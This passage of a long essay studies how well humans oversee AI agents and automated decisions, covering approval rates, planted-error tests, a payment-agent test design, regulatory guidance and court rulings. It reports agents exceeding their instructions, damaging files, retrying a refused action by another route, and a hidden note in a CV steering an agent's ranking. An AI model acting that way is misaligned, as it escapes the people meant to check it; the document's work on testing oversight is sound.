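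Ordinary mistakes can build up in the same way. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 experts for a framework on validating agents in drug development. The experts warned that steps that each look correct can still lead to a bad result. For example, an agent that ranks hospitals for a clinical trial might read the trial's requirements correctly and find the right enrolment history, but leave out whether the hospitals have room for more patients.

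Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and found that the fault typically entered when the run was 18 per cent complete. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. An AI system read and labelled the logs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a reviewer who sees only the latest request will often lack the information needed to spot the error.

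An approval request may be hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands rather than their effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that script to run. The paper counts 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails.

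Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 per cent of actions by agents built on its models are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones. Restoring the agent to an earlier state does not reverse a payment, and Wang and colleagues note that a restored agent may pay again. A test should therefore report separately how often reviewers catch irreversible errors.

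### Approval rates in Anthropic's data

Anthropic has published two approval rates for permission prompts in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93 per cent, and the later announcement gives the 97 per cent mentioned at the start. Neither post specifies which users or dates its figure covers, so the difference is not evidence that people became less careful.

Both rates leave out commands that ran without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or turned them off for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. If users mostly silence requests they consider routine, the remaining requests should be riskier on average, which makes a 97 per cent approval rate less reassuring.

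Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, and users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

People supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

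Not every interruption means the user caught an error, though. The most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), but 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In another 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who stay for 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten.

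*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids that last problem by following the same people over time. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 repeat reviewers of agent-written code changes. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on individual lines. The agent-written changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

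We would expect this if reviewers were approving out of habit as their workload grew, which is the paper's explanation. But the reviewers may also have learned what the agents do well, as the radiologists may have done with their software. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to count the bugs that reviewers let through early and late.

### Experiments with planted actions

In Anthropic's planted-command test, people blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The long run of prompts may have worn them down, or the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. A future test could separate these explanations by giving everyone a long session and planting the command at a random point.

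Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps reviewers. They assigned each of 80 volunteers one of four interfaces and 12 requests to approve or refuse, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Detection rate | False override rate | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
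| Details, original instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Linking the relevant steps may have helped further, but the difference in detection between the last two rows could be chance. Reviewers with more information also refused more safe requests, so part of the gain came from a greater willingness to object. But reviewers who saw linked steps were also better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, with a sensitivity, calculated from the pooled results, of about 1.8 compared with 1.3 for those who saw the short description.

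At these rates, someone who used the better interface to review 100 requests a day, nearly all safe, would spend about 55 minutes instead of 27 and refuse about 14 safe requests instead of eight. They would probably catch a smaller share of the unsafe requests than the volunteers did, because unsafe requests would be rare. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the interface linked the steps.

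In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40 per cent of the seven actions that went beyond the request.

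A second group saw only ten actions that an AI model had passed on to them, including all seven that went too far. Unwanted actions made up 70 per cent of their requests, compared with 39 per cent in the first group, yet they approved 46 per cent of the unwanted actions. The difference in approval rates between the groups could be chance, but there is no sign that the screening made people more alert. They may have assumed that the model had already stopped anything serious.

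A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, which sent the decision back to them. They then approved 67 per cent of the unwanted actions they saw.

Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. Many travellers would welcome an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88 per cent of the first group allowed it. By comparison, 35 per cent let the agent read their bank transactions. Leaving out the airport call lowers the group's approval rate for unwanted actions from 40 to 32 per cent.

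In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what people notice when nobody has asked them to look for errors. They tampered with AI agents and gave them to 303 participants to use for ordinary tasks. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed how the agent ranked job candidates. Participants noticed something unusual in 8.6 per cent of cases when they received only a general warning at the start, and in 25 per cent when alerts interrupted their work to flag suspicious output.

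Technical professionals did no better than others on the two coding tasks, although those groups were small. These figures come from questions participants answered after finishing all their tasks, not from decisions to approve or refuse, so they can't be compared directly with the detection rates above.

### Planted bugs in code

There is less evidence about whether people catch planted bugs in AI-written code. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code with planted faults in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026). Participants spent more time on passages labelled as AI-written, up to 60 per cent more for complex code, even though people had written all the code. But the researchers did not score whether anyone found the faults.

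Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, planted bugs in AI-written code for 917 programming students. To teach debugging, they warned the students that the code might be wrong and showed them which tests it failed. The results therefore can't be used as a detection rate, but the method of making the bugs is useful. The software took code that passed every test, had an AI model write up to five faulty versions, and used the first one that ran but failed a test.

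A company that plants bugs in an agent's code to test its reviewers would need to hide the test that each bug fails. Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers had begun to treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct. A planted bug that passes all the visible tests would show whether reviewers also read the code.

### A safe test for a payment agent

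A company might use an agent to read suppliers' invoices and propose bank transfers, which clerks approve or refuse. Each request shows the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, with links to the agent's log and the company's supplier list. A tester wants to know whether the clerks notice an altered account number, as they would need to do to catch invoice fraud.

The tester invents a supplier, with a purchase order, some past invoices and an entry in the supplier list. When a new invoice arrives, the agent's payment request has a different account number from the one on the list. The clerk can see in the log that the number came from an email announcing a change of bank, which nobody had confirmed. Other invented suppliers are controls. Some keep their usual account, and others have a new one that a colleague has confirmed by phone, so a clerk can't do well by refusing every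 change.

As in the benefits office, the payment software keeps a list of planted cases, but here the tester must hide it from the agent as well as from the clerks. When a clerk approves a planted case, the software sends the agent a normal confirmation but sends nothing to the bank. The agent may then try to mark the invoice as paid or email the supplier, so the tester must direct those steps to a copy of the accounts and a test mailbox. As a second safeguard, the altered account number can be that of a little-known account the company owns, so the money stays in the company if the software sends the payment anyway.

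The tester mainly scores whether the money would have been sent. A clerk who refuses the request, or holds it until somebody confirms the new number, has caught the error. A clerk who approves it has missed the error, even if they first questioned the agent and got a reassuring answer. If the clerk approves the transfer and reports the mistake an hour later, the tester records a late catch separately, because the bank might be unable to recall a real payment by then. The false override rate is the share of control requests that clerks refuse.

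The tester also plants each request at a random time and records how many requests the clerk had already handled that day. The tester can then compare how often clerks catch planted requests early and late in a long run. The calculations for the benefits office apply here too, so a few planted requests per clerk aren't enough to judge any individual clerk.

The test should continue after the first refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If the payment agent proposes the same transfer again, a clerk who refuses the first request and approves the second has still let the money go. A clerk with a 60 per cent chance of refusing each request, regardless of earlier ones, would refuse three in a row only 22 per cent of the time. Most people would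 probably become more suspicious after the first request, and the test can check whether they do.

A harder version of the test spreads the error over two requests. The agent first asks to update the supplier's account number, and 20 requests later it asks to pay an invoice to the new number. The payment matches the company's records, so a clerk must either catch the change when it happens or look back through the history. The tester should score the two requests together and count a refusal of either one as a catch.

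A clerk who refuses a planted transfer may phone the bank or warn colleagues about fraud, so the software should reveal the test immediately after a refusal. Evans and colleagues did the same when radiologists tried to report a planted cancer. Clerks who approve a planted transfer can find out privately when the test ends. Clerks who catch one early will expect more, so the tester should compare each clerk's result on the first planted request with their later results.

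### Work that takes hours to check

Comparing two account numbers takes seconds, but agents also produce work that is much harder to verify. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies in which technology workers checked the work of a web-browsing agent. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

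In the last study, participants spent nearly four minutes on each finished task and judged about three-quarters of the answers correctly. A redesigned interface helped people find errors faster but did not clearly improve their accuracy. When people using the new interface accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it than people using the old one.

An expert may need hours to establish whether an agent has done a longer task correctly. Wang and colleagues left seven of the longest logs out of their study because nobody could read them in one pass. Planted errors help because the tester already knows what is wrong. But testers still need blind re-review to find out whether reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones. At five hours per task, rechecking 500 tasks would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

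A company could reduce the burden on reviewers by dividing the work into stages that a person can check in a few minutes. It could then test reviewers by planting errors in each stage, but it would also need to plant some errors that are visible only when the stages are combined.

### When software screens the requests first

Automated screening changes which requests people see. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits within the project can proceed without further checks, and an AI classifier decides whether to block most other actions. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The software prompts the user if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

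Suppose a company instead sent every blocked action to a person. Out of 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, that person would see about 17 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, and would never see the other three dangerous ones. About 30 per cent of the person's queue would be dangerous, compared with 0.2 per cent without screening. The override rate would rise sharply even if the person worked as before, and a detection rate measured before the change would no longer apply.

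Human review of the actions that software allows may add little, because people and software can miss the same errors. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands and, as the developer Simon Willison pointed out, missed the other 11 per cent. The human testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, or 5 per cent. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 89.6 per cent, only slightly more than auto mode alone.

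*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI code-review agents on bugs that people had confirmed, and found that the bugs human reviewers had missed were also harder for the agents to find. The best agent found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught before the code became part of the project, but only 64.2 per cent of those that people had found afterwards.

A person may still help when the classifier wrongly concludes that the user has agreed to a dangerous action, because the user knows what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but made this mistake. Testers could plant requests of this kind, such as one to delete branches on a shared server after the user has asked only to "clean up old branches", and see whether the user refuses.

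## What regulators ask for as evidence of review

Data protection authorities have written much of the official advice on how to tell real human review from a formality. An organisation that wants to avoid the special rules on solely automated decisions must claim that a person took a real part in its decisions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, organisations must be able to show that they comply, but neither law specifies what evidence is enough. The authorities have tried to fill this gap with toolkits, checklists and draft guidance, which do not have the force of law.

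The rules also cover only some kinds of human review. They apply to a clerk who approves a benefit refusal, but usually not to a programmer who lets a coding agent delete files, because deleting files is not a decision about a person.

### The ICO's toolkit

UK law used to prohibit most significant decisions taken solely by software. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, explains that the law now allows many more of them if the organisation provides safeguards. An organisation with careless reviewers may therefore be taking decisions it could lawfully have automated. But it breaks the law if it omits the safeguards because it wrongly believes its reviewers are taking the decisions.

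The ICO's audit toolkit separates "ways to meet our expectations" from "options to consider". The first group includes the log of overrides with reasons, a manageable caseload for each reviewer, and a written test plan with a sample size, a target accuracy and a tolerable error rate. The organisation chooses these numbers itself. The plan tests for errors in the system's outputs, so an organisation could complete it without finding out how many errors its reviewers catch.

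Requiring reasons only for overrides can discourage reviewers from making them. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), reports that a handbook at the Polish job centres told staff the system recorded every change. A trainer warned them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". The ICO's toolkit partly avoids this problem by also asking organisations to record what reviewers considered in reaching final decisions, which should include approvals.

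One option the ICO lists for consideration is "mystery shopping", in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". The wording is unclear. Its literal meaning is that the tester supplies false information after a reviewer disagrees with the system, perhaps to see whether the reviewer gives in. The ICO more likely means that the tester supplies false information to see whether the reviewer disagrees, which would be a seeded-error test. An organisation that followed the literal reading would test only reviewers who had already disagreed, and would learn nothing about those who approve everything.

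The ICO's 2019 advice, as summarised by the law firm blog Data Protection Report, was that organisations should regularly produce monitoring reports that flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. These reviewers' decisions may then count as solely automated. A careful reviewer of an accurate system would also agree nearly all the time, but should not be flagged if they can demonstrate that assessment. Many reviewers, however, would have little to show beyond a list of approvals. Notes on each case or a good result on planted errors would help them.

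Organisations tend to give reassuring answers when asked whether they check AI outputs. In a government survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment, 84 per cent of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 2 per cent reported no oversight. In another survey, 1 per cent of UK businesses that handled digital personal data said they used automated decision-making. The ICO suggests that this figure is low because many firms keep a person involved and describe their software as decision support. If those people approve whatever the software recommends without reviewing it, the true share of businesses using automated decision-making is higher.

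### Checking some decisions and testing some reviewers

In draft guidance published for consultation in March 2026, the ICO says that an organisation that wants to avoid the rules on automated decisions should meaningfully involve a person in every decision it takes about somebody. The person should be trained, look at the relevant information, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data is not enough. The ICO also says that ad hoc spot checks are insufficient, because they leave some decisions unchecked. It tells organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved.

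The ICO's objection applies when staff review only a sample of the software's decisions. Suppose software decides 10,000 loan applications and staff look at 500 of them. The other 9,500 applicants have had a solely automated decision, however carefully staff examined the 500. The objection doesn't apply if staff review all 10,000 applications and an auditor rechecks 500 of their decisions. Every applicant has then had a human review, and the auditor's sample helps to show how good those reviews were.

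### The Dutch guidance and the tax office

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. The accompanying press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the guidance as practical help for organisations. The final guidance includes continuous monitoring with measures such as override rates, according to *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, a summary by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

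The March 2025 consultation draft shows how the authority thought such monitoring might work. It calls the override rate a simple measure and "a starting point for further investigation", which is about all the rate can be used for. It also describes mystery shopping much more clearly than the ICO does. In the draft's version, the organisation repeatedly introduces misleading data or wrong outputs and checks that reviewers detect the errors and disagree.

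The draft also suggests giving reviewers some cases to decide without the algorithm, which can help distinguish deference from a lack of skill. Organisations should count complaints and objections too. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, and suggests that managers can prevent this through the way they monitor reviewers and explain the monitoring to staff.

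In August 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied its ideas to the Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, which uses more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for attention. The authority's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which explains its request for a plan, reports that the tax office said people were involved in the process for more than three-quarters of the tools. Nearly 15 per cent had no human involvement, and the tax office did not know whether people were involved for a few others.

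The authority did not accept the three-quarters figure as proof. It told the tax office to assess whether human involvement was meaningful and, if necessary, investigate. Staff should have all the relevant information, understand roughly why a tool selected a case, and be able and willing to overrule the tool. A decision made under time pressure or with a confusing system could still count as solely automated. Some tools don't need a human reviewer because their selections have no significant effect on the taxpayer.

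The authority urgently requested a plan by 1 December 2025 and said it would check how the tax office (Belastingdienst) carried it out. In its response, the tax office wrote that one of the authority's serious concerns was that meaningful human involvement was sometimes absent, or that the office had not yet been able to demonstrate it. Without that proof, the office cannot rely on its staff's work as a legal safeguard, even if they worked carefully.

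The same authority fined Uber €825 million, and Uber has appealed. The case concerned decisions with no prior human review, so it does not establish how thorough a review has to be. A company whose staff approve every output within seconds cannot tell from the fine whether a regulator would accept their involvement.

### The checklist for EU institutions

The EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, has published a more detailed list of measures, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance, but it includes most of what an investigator would want to know.

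Under the checklist, institutions should track how often reviewers override the system, how many errors they detect, and how quickly they react. Institutions should also limit reviewers' workload and regularly plant errors ("anomaly injections"), recording how accurately and how fast reviewers respond to each one. Reviewers should practise deciding without the system, and institutions should reassess their oversight whenever they update the software.

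The EDPS recommends planting errors only when this will not affect individuals or harm reviewers' performance. The second condition should allow a small test but rule out one that doubles the reviewers' queue, because the extra work could cause mistakes.

Institutions should also audit a fixed share of decision logs (the EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example) and include different kinds of outcome. At that rate, a benefits office that handles 200 cases a day would recheck 20. If an auditor needed 20 minutes to decide each case from the original documents, this would take almost seven hours a day. Checking only that reviewers had filled in the logs would be much faster, but it would reveal little about whether the decisions were right.

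A fixed percentage also gives small offices too little information and large ones more than they need. At 10 per cent, an office that makes 50 decisions a month would recheck five. If all five were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. An office with 100,000 decisions would recheck 10,000, although a random sample of 500 might be enough to show whether reviewers were missing errors on a large scale. A minimum number of cases would be a better requirement, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on sample size.

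The EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, its design is deficient and the institution should not put it into use until the problem is fixed. It does not treat frequent overrides as a sign of good oversight. This position guards against using reviewers to excuse bad software, but it could also give managers a reason to keep the override rate low. That is another argument for measuring the detection rate alongside the override rate.

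In its earlier briefing, the EDPS suggests that an organisation should presume decisions are automated where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. That would shift the burden of proof to the organisation. But the EDPS says the briefing offers no legal interpretation, so an organisation could not be penalised merely for ignoring this suggestion.

### The AI Act and California's definition

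The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months in most cases.

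Neither article sets a detection rate or describes a way to measure one. A regulator could still argue that oversight is not effective if it misses most errors, and a seeded-error test would be good evidence of this. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But two people who defer to the software could formally meet this requirement.

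The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. A standard could give companies a common method for testing oversight, which the Act's articles do not provide. In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommended the EDPS checklist to companies preparing for the next phase of European AI rules.

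California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in binding rules, which businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must follow from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets these conditions, the business must follow the rules on automated decisions, which include telling people about the technology and, in many cases, letting them opt out.

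The requirement to analyse the output is useful because authority and training alone do not satisfy it. A manager who has the authority to reject a score but never opens the application has not analysed anything. But the definition does not say how a business should prove that analysis took place.

### How banks track overrides

Banks have recorded overrides of credit models for many years. For example, a model might place a borrower in a high-risk group, and a loan officer who knows about the borrower's new contract might move them to a lower-risk group. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, advised banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how they turned out. The supervisors considered frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, a likely sign that the bank should revise the model.

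The supervisors mainly used overrides to test the model. A bank whose officers approved every rating would have no overrides to analyse, and might take this as a sign that the model worked well. To test the officers, the bank would need to look at the borrowers they left in the wrong group.

Under EU law, banks that use their own risk ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold must document when staff may override a rating, record who approved each override, and analyse what happened to the loans afterwards. The analysis must include the results for each person responsible. Few other organisations that use automated decisions have to examine individual reviewers in this way.

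Banks can check overrides against outcomes because they eventually learn which borrowers fail to repay. If 100 borrowers whom an officer moved to a safer group default as often as those the model originally placed there, the overrides were probably reasonable. If they default twice as often, the officer may have been too generous, although a recession or a handful of unlucky borrowers could produce the same result. Banks cannot learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Outcomes for overridden ratings also do not show how many bad ratings the officer accepted, so a bank has to compare them with outcomes for ratings that staff left unchanged.

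### Numerical pass marks outside aviation

Airport authorities prescribe planted images and minimum standards for screeners. The ICO, the Dutch consultation draft and the EDPS recommend or suggest similar tests for automated decisions, but none requires organisations to plant errors or sets a minimum detection rate. The EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example of the share of logs to sample, not as a performance standard for reviewers.

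US federal laboratory rules set numerical standards for a similar kind of work, examining cervical smears for signs of cancer. Staff who do this must take a test every year, usually on ten slides, and the pass mark is 90 per cent. Before reporting results, laboratories must have a qualified person re-examine at least 10 per cent of the cases that screeners have judged negative. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours.

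These rules apply to people reading slides and were not written to test whether people accept a computer's wrong answers. People also know when they are taking the annual test, and its ten slides are too few to prove much about one person. Re-examining negative cases is closer to what human review of automated decisions needs, because it checks for errors in results that somebody has already passed.

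| Text | Legal status | Test of reviewers | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO toolkit | Advice | Mystery shopping, as an option | None |
| Dutch consultation draft | Draft advice | Mystery shopping, as a suggestion | None |
| EDPS checklist | Voluntary self-assessment | Regular planted errors | None |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding once they apply | None specified | None |
| California's definition | Binding from January 2027 | None specified | None |
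| EU bank capital rules | Binding | Results of each person's overrides | None |
| US rules on cervical smears | Binding | Annual open test and re-examination of negatives | 90% on the annual test |

A regulator could require each organisation to publish its detection rate and false override rate, along with the kinds of errors it planted and how often they appeared. Once the regulator had comparable results from several organisations, it could set a pass mark for a particular use. A single pass mark for every kind of automated decision would make little sense, because the results depend heavily on which errors an organisation plants.

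### Requiring evidence before deployment

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 paper and argues that testing should come first. He found that the policies relied on people to do things that research suggests they often cannot do, such as recognise when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that promising human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, because it gives the public a sense of security that the evidence does not justify.

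"The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms", by Ben Green, proposes that an agency must justify using an algorithm at all before it adopts one. If the justification relies on human oversight, the agency should produce evidence that the oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

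Later experiments support his concern. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals worked on hiring and lending decisions with help from AI. Only one of the two systems used was designed to reduce discrimination. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. These results would have given an agency no basis for promising that its staff would filter out unfair recommendations.

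The best reply to Green is that some of the necessary evidence does not exist until people use the system in their daily work. An agency that tested its reviewers only before deployment could get a flattering result, as happened in the test session with radiologists. A long wait for better evidence also does harm if people make more mistakes under the existing process, in which they decide without software. Agencies have rarely tested that process with planted errors either.

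Defenders of human review can add that it does more than catch errors. In the Dutch draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens links it to human dignity and to a person's individual circumstances. Its example is a warehouse worker whom an algorithm marks as an underperformer for arriving late after a dentist appointment. The worker may value a chance to explain this to somebody, whatever share of errors that person catches on average. But a manager who never checks the calendar doesn't give the worker that chance, and a tester can plant a similar case to find out whether managers check.

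These replies are better reasons to test twice than to skip testing beforehand. An agency could first plant errors in a trial with invented cases, and abandon or redesign the system if reviewers missed most of them even though they knew they were being tested. If reviewers did well, the agency could start with a limited number of real cases and repeat the test without telling reviewers which cases were planted. It would extend the system only if reviewers did well again. The Dutch draft already recommends part of this, a trial with reviewers before deployment, with the results recorded in a data protection impact assessment.

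Whether such a requirement would work depends on enforcement. EU organisations have to carry out these impact assessments before starting any processing likely to pose a high risk to people. At the Dutch tax office, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that fewer than 10 per cent of the more than 100 selection tools belonged to a process with a completed assessment. Some tools were older than the requirement, and the oldest dated from the mid-1990s. A new duty to test human review would probably have the same problem with systems already in use, unless the law also set a date by which organisations had to test them or switch them off.

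## What a court could accept as proof

Courts have had to decide whether a person took a real part in a decision that software proposed. They have relied on company statements, internal guidelines and descriptions of how staff worked, not on tests of whether reviewers notice errors. The European cases depend on data protection law, and the main American ones depend on what health insurers promised their customers.

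### Uber's specialist team

Several drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber told the BBC that it closed accounts only after manual reviews by a specialist team, according to Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence. It found on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

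Under the GDPR, a person affected by a solely automated decision can ask how the software reached it, so Uber's claim of human review was also a reason to refuse the drivers' request for information. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, notes that Uber gave no examples or figures for drivers its team had contacted between a temporary block and a final decision. Even a simple record of such conversations might have helped Uber.

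According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court held that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three drivers but found too little evidence of this for another. This suggests that Uber had to support its claim of human review, and that each driver needed enough facts about their own case. Uber also could not withhold everything as a trade secret. In October 2023, the court ruled that Uber had failed to comply.

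On the same day as the Uber ruling, the court decided a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The drivers wanted to know their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how Ola allocated rides, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 entry. The court treated calculating fraud scores and assigning rides as automated decisions. Evidence about a review team would probably not have helped Ola much with the rides, because software assigns them before anyone could examine the choice.

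### SCHUFA and the banks that follow its scores

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the scores to banks. It argued that it made no decisions about people because the banks decided whether to lend. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. According to the law firm Michalsons, this applies if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract.

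The court relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. It did not examine how loan officers worked. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, any human involvement in those refusals did not change the result. The case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

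Under this test, an agreement rate could matter a great deal in court even though it is weak evidence of how carefully anyone worked. A loan officer who reads every file and still refuses 97 of 100 people with low scores may be drawing strongly on the score. The bank could reply that those people also had low incomes or large debts. It could test this by having loan officers decide a random sample of low-scoring applications without seeing the score. If they still refused 95 in 100, the score was making little difference, but if they refused only 50, it was deciding many of the cases. No court has yet said whether such an experiment would be enough.

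People who suspect that a score decided their case may struggle to prove it, because the evidence of how a bank used the score is usually in the bank's files. In a case about a credit report, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), confirmed that the right to an explanation requires an actual automated decision, not just the possibility that a score affected someone.

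### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed software to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work, as Poland had. The data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The AMS pointed to internal guidelines that gave its advisers the final decision. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), the authority replied that these guidelines did not bind the AMS, that nobody could check whether staff followed them, and that some decisions might rest on the computer's profile alone.

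A lower court sided with the AMS, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment in December 2023 and ordered a new review. In September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS. It found that advisers kept full authority over decisions, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR*. By then the AMS had already had to delete the system's data and the project was over, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports.

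This is the best ruling so far for an organisation that relies on its reviewers' formal authority. It gives weaker support to a system already in use, because the logs may record what staff do with that authority. Polish clerks could also refuse a computed profile, but they changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles. In January 2026 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2026), still maintained that the strict rules can cover AI systems that do much of the preparation for a human decision.

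The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply, so an organisation in the EU would be unwise to assume that the other side must prove its reviewers are careless. In another case from December 2023, about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. The court also said that judges could not treat an expert report as automatically necessary and sufficient proof. Both points could easily be applied to human review, but that is an inference from a case about data security.

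### What Cigna's doctors had to do

The lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx system, the source of the figure of 1.2 seconds per denial, depends partly on the wording of Cigna's health plans, in which Cigna promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software and signed the denials.

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading. The judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. California law also requires a licensed professional to make such denials, and the judge doubted that a doctor could oversee the algorithm in 1.2 seconds. But on a motion to dismiss, a judge must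 assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

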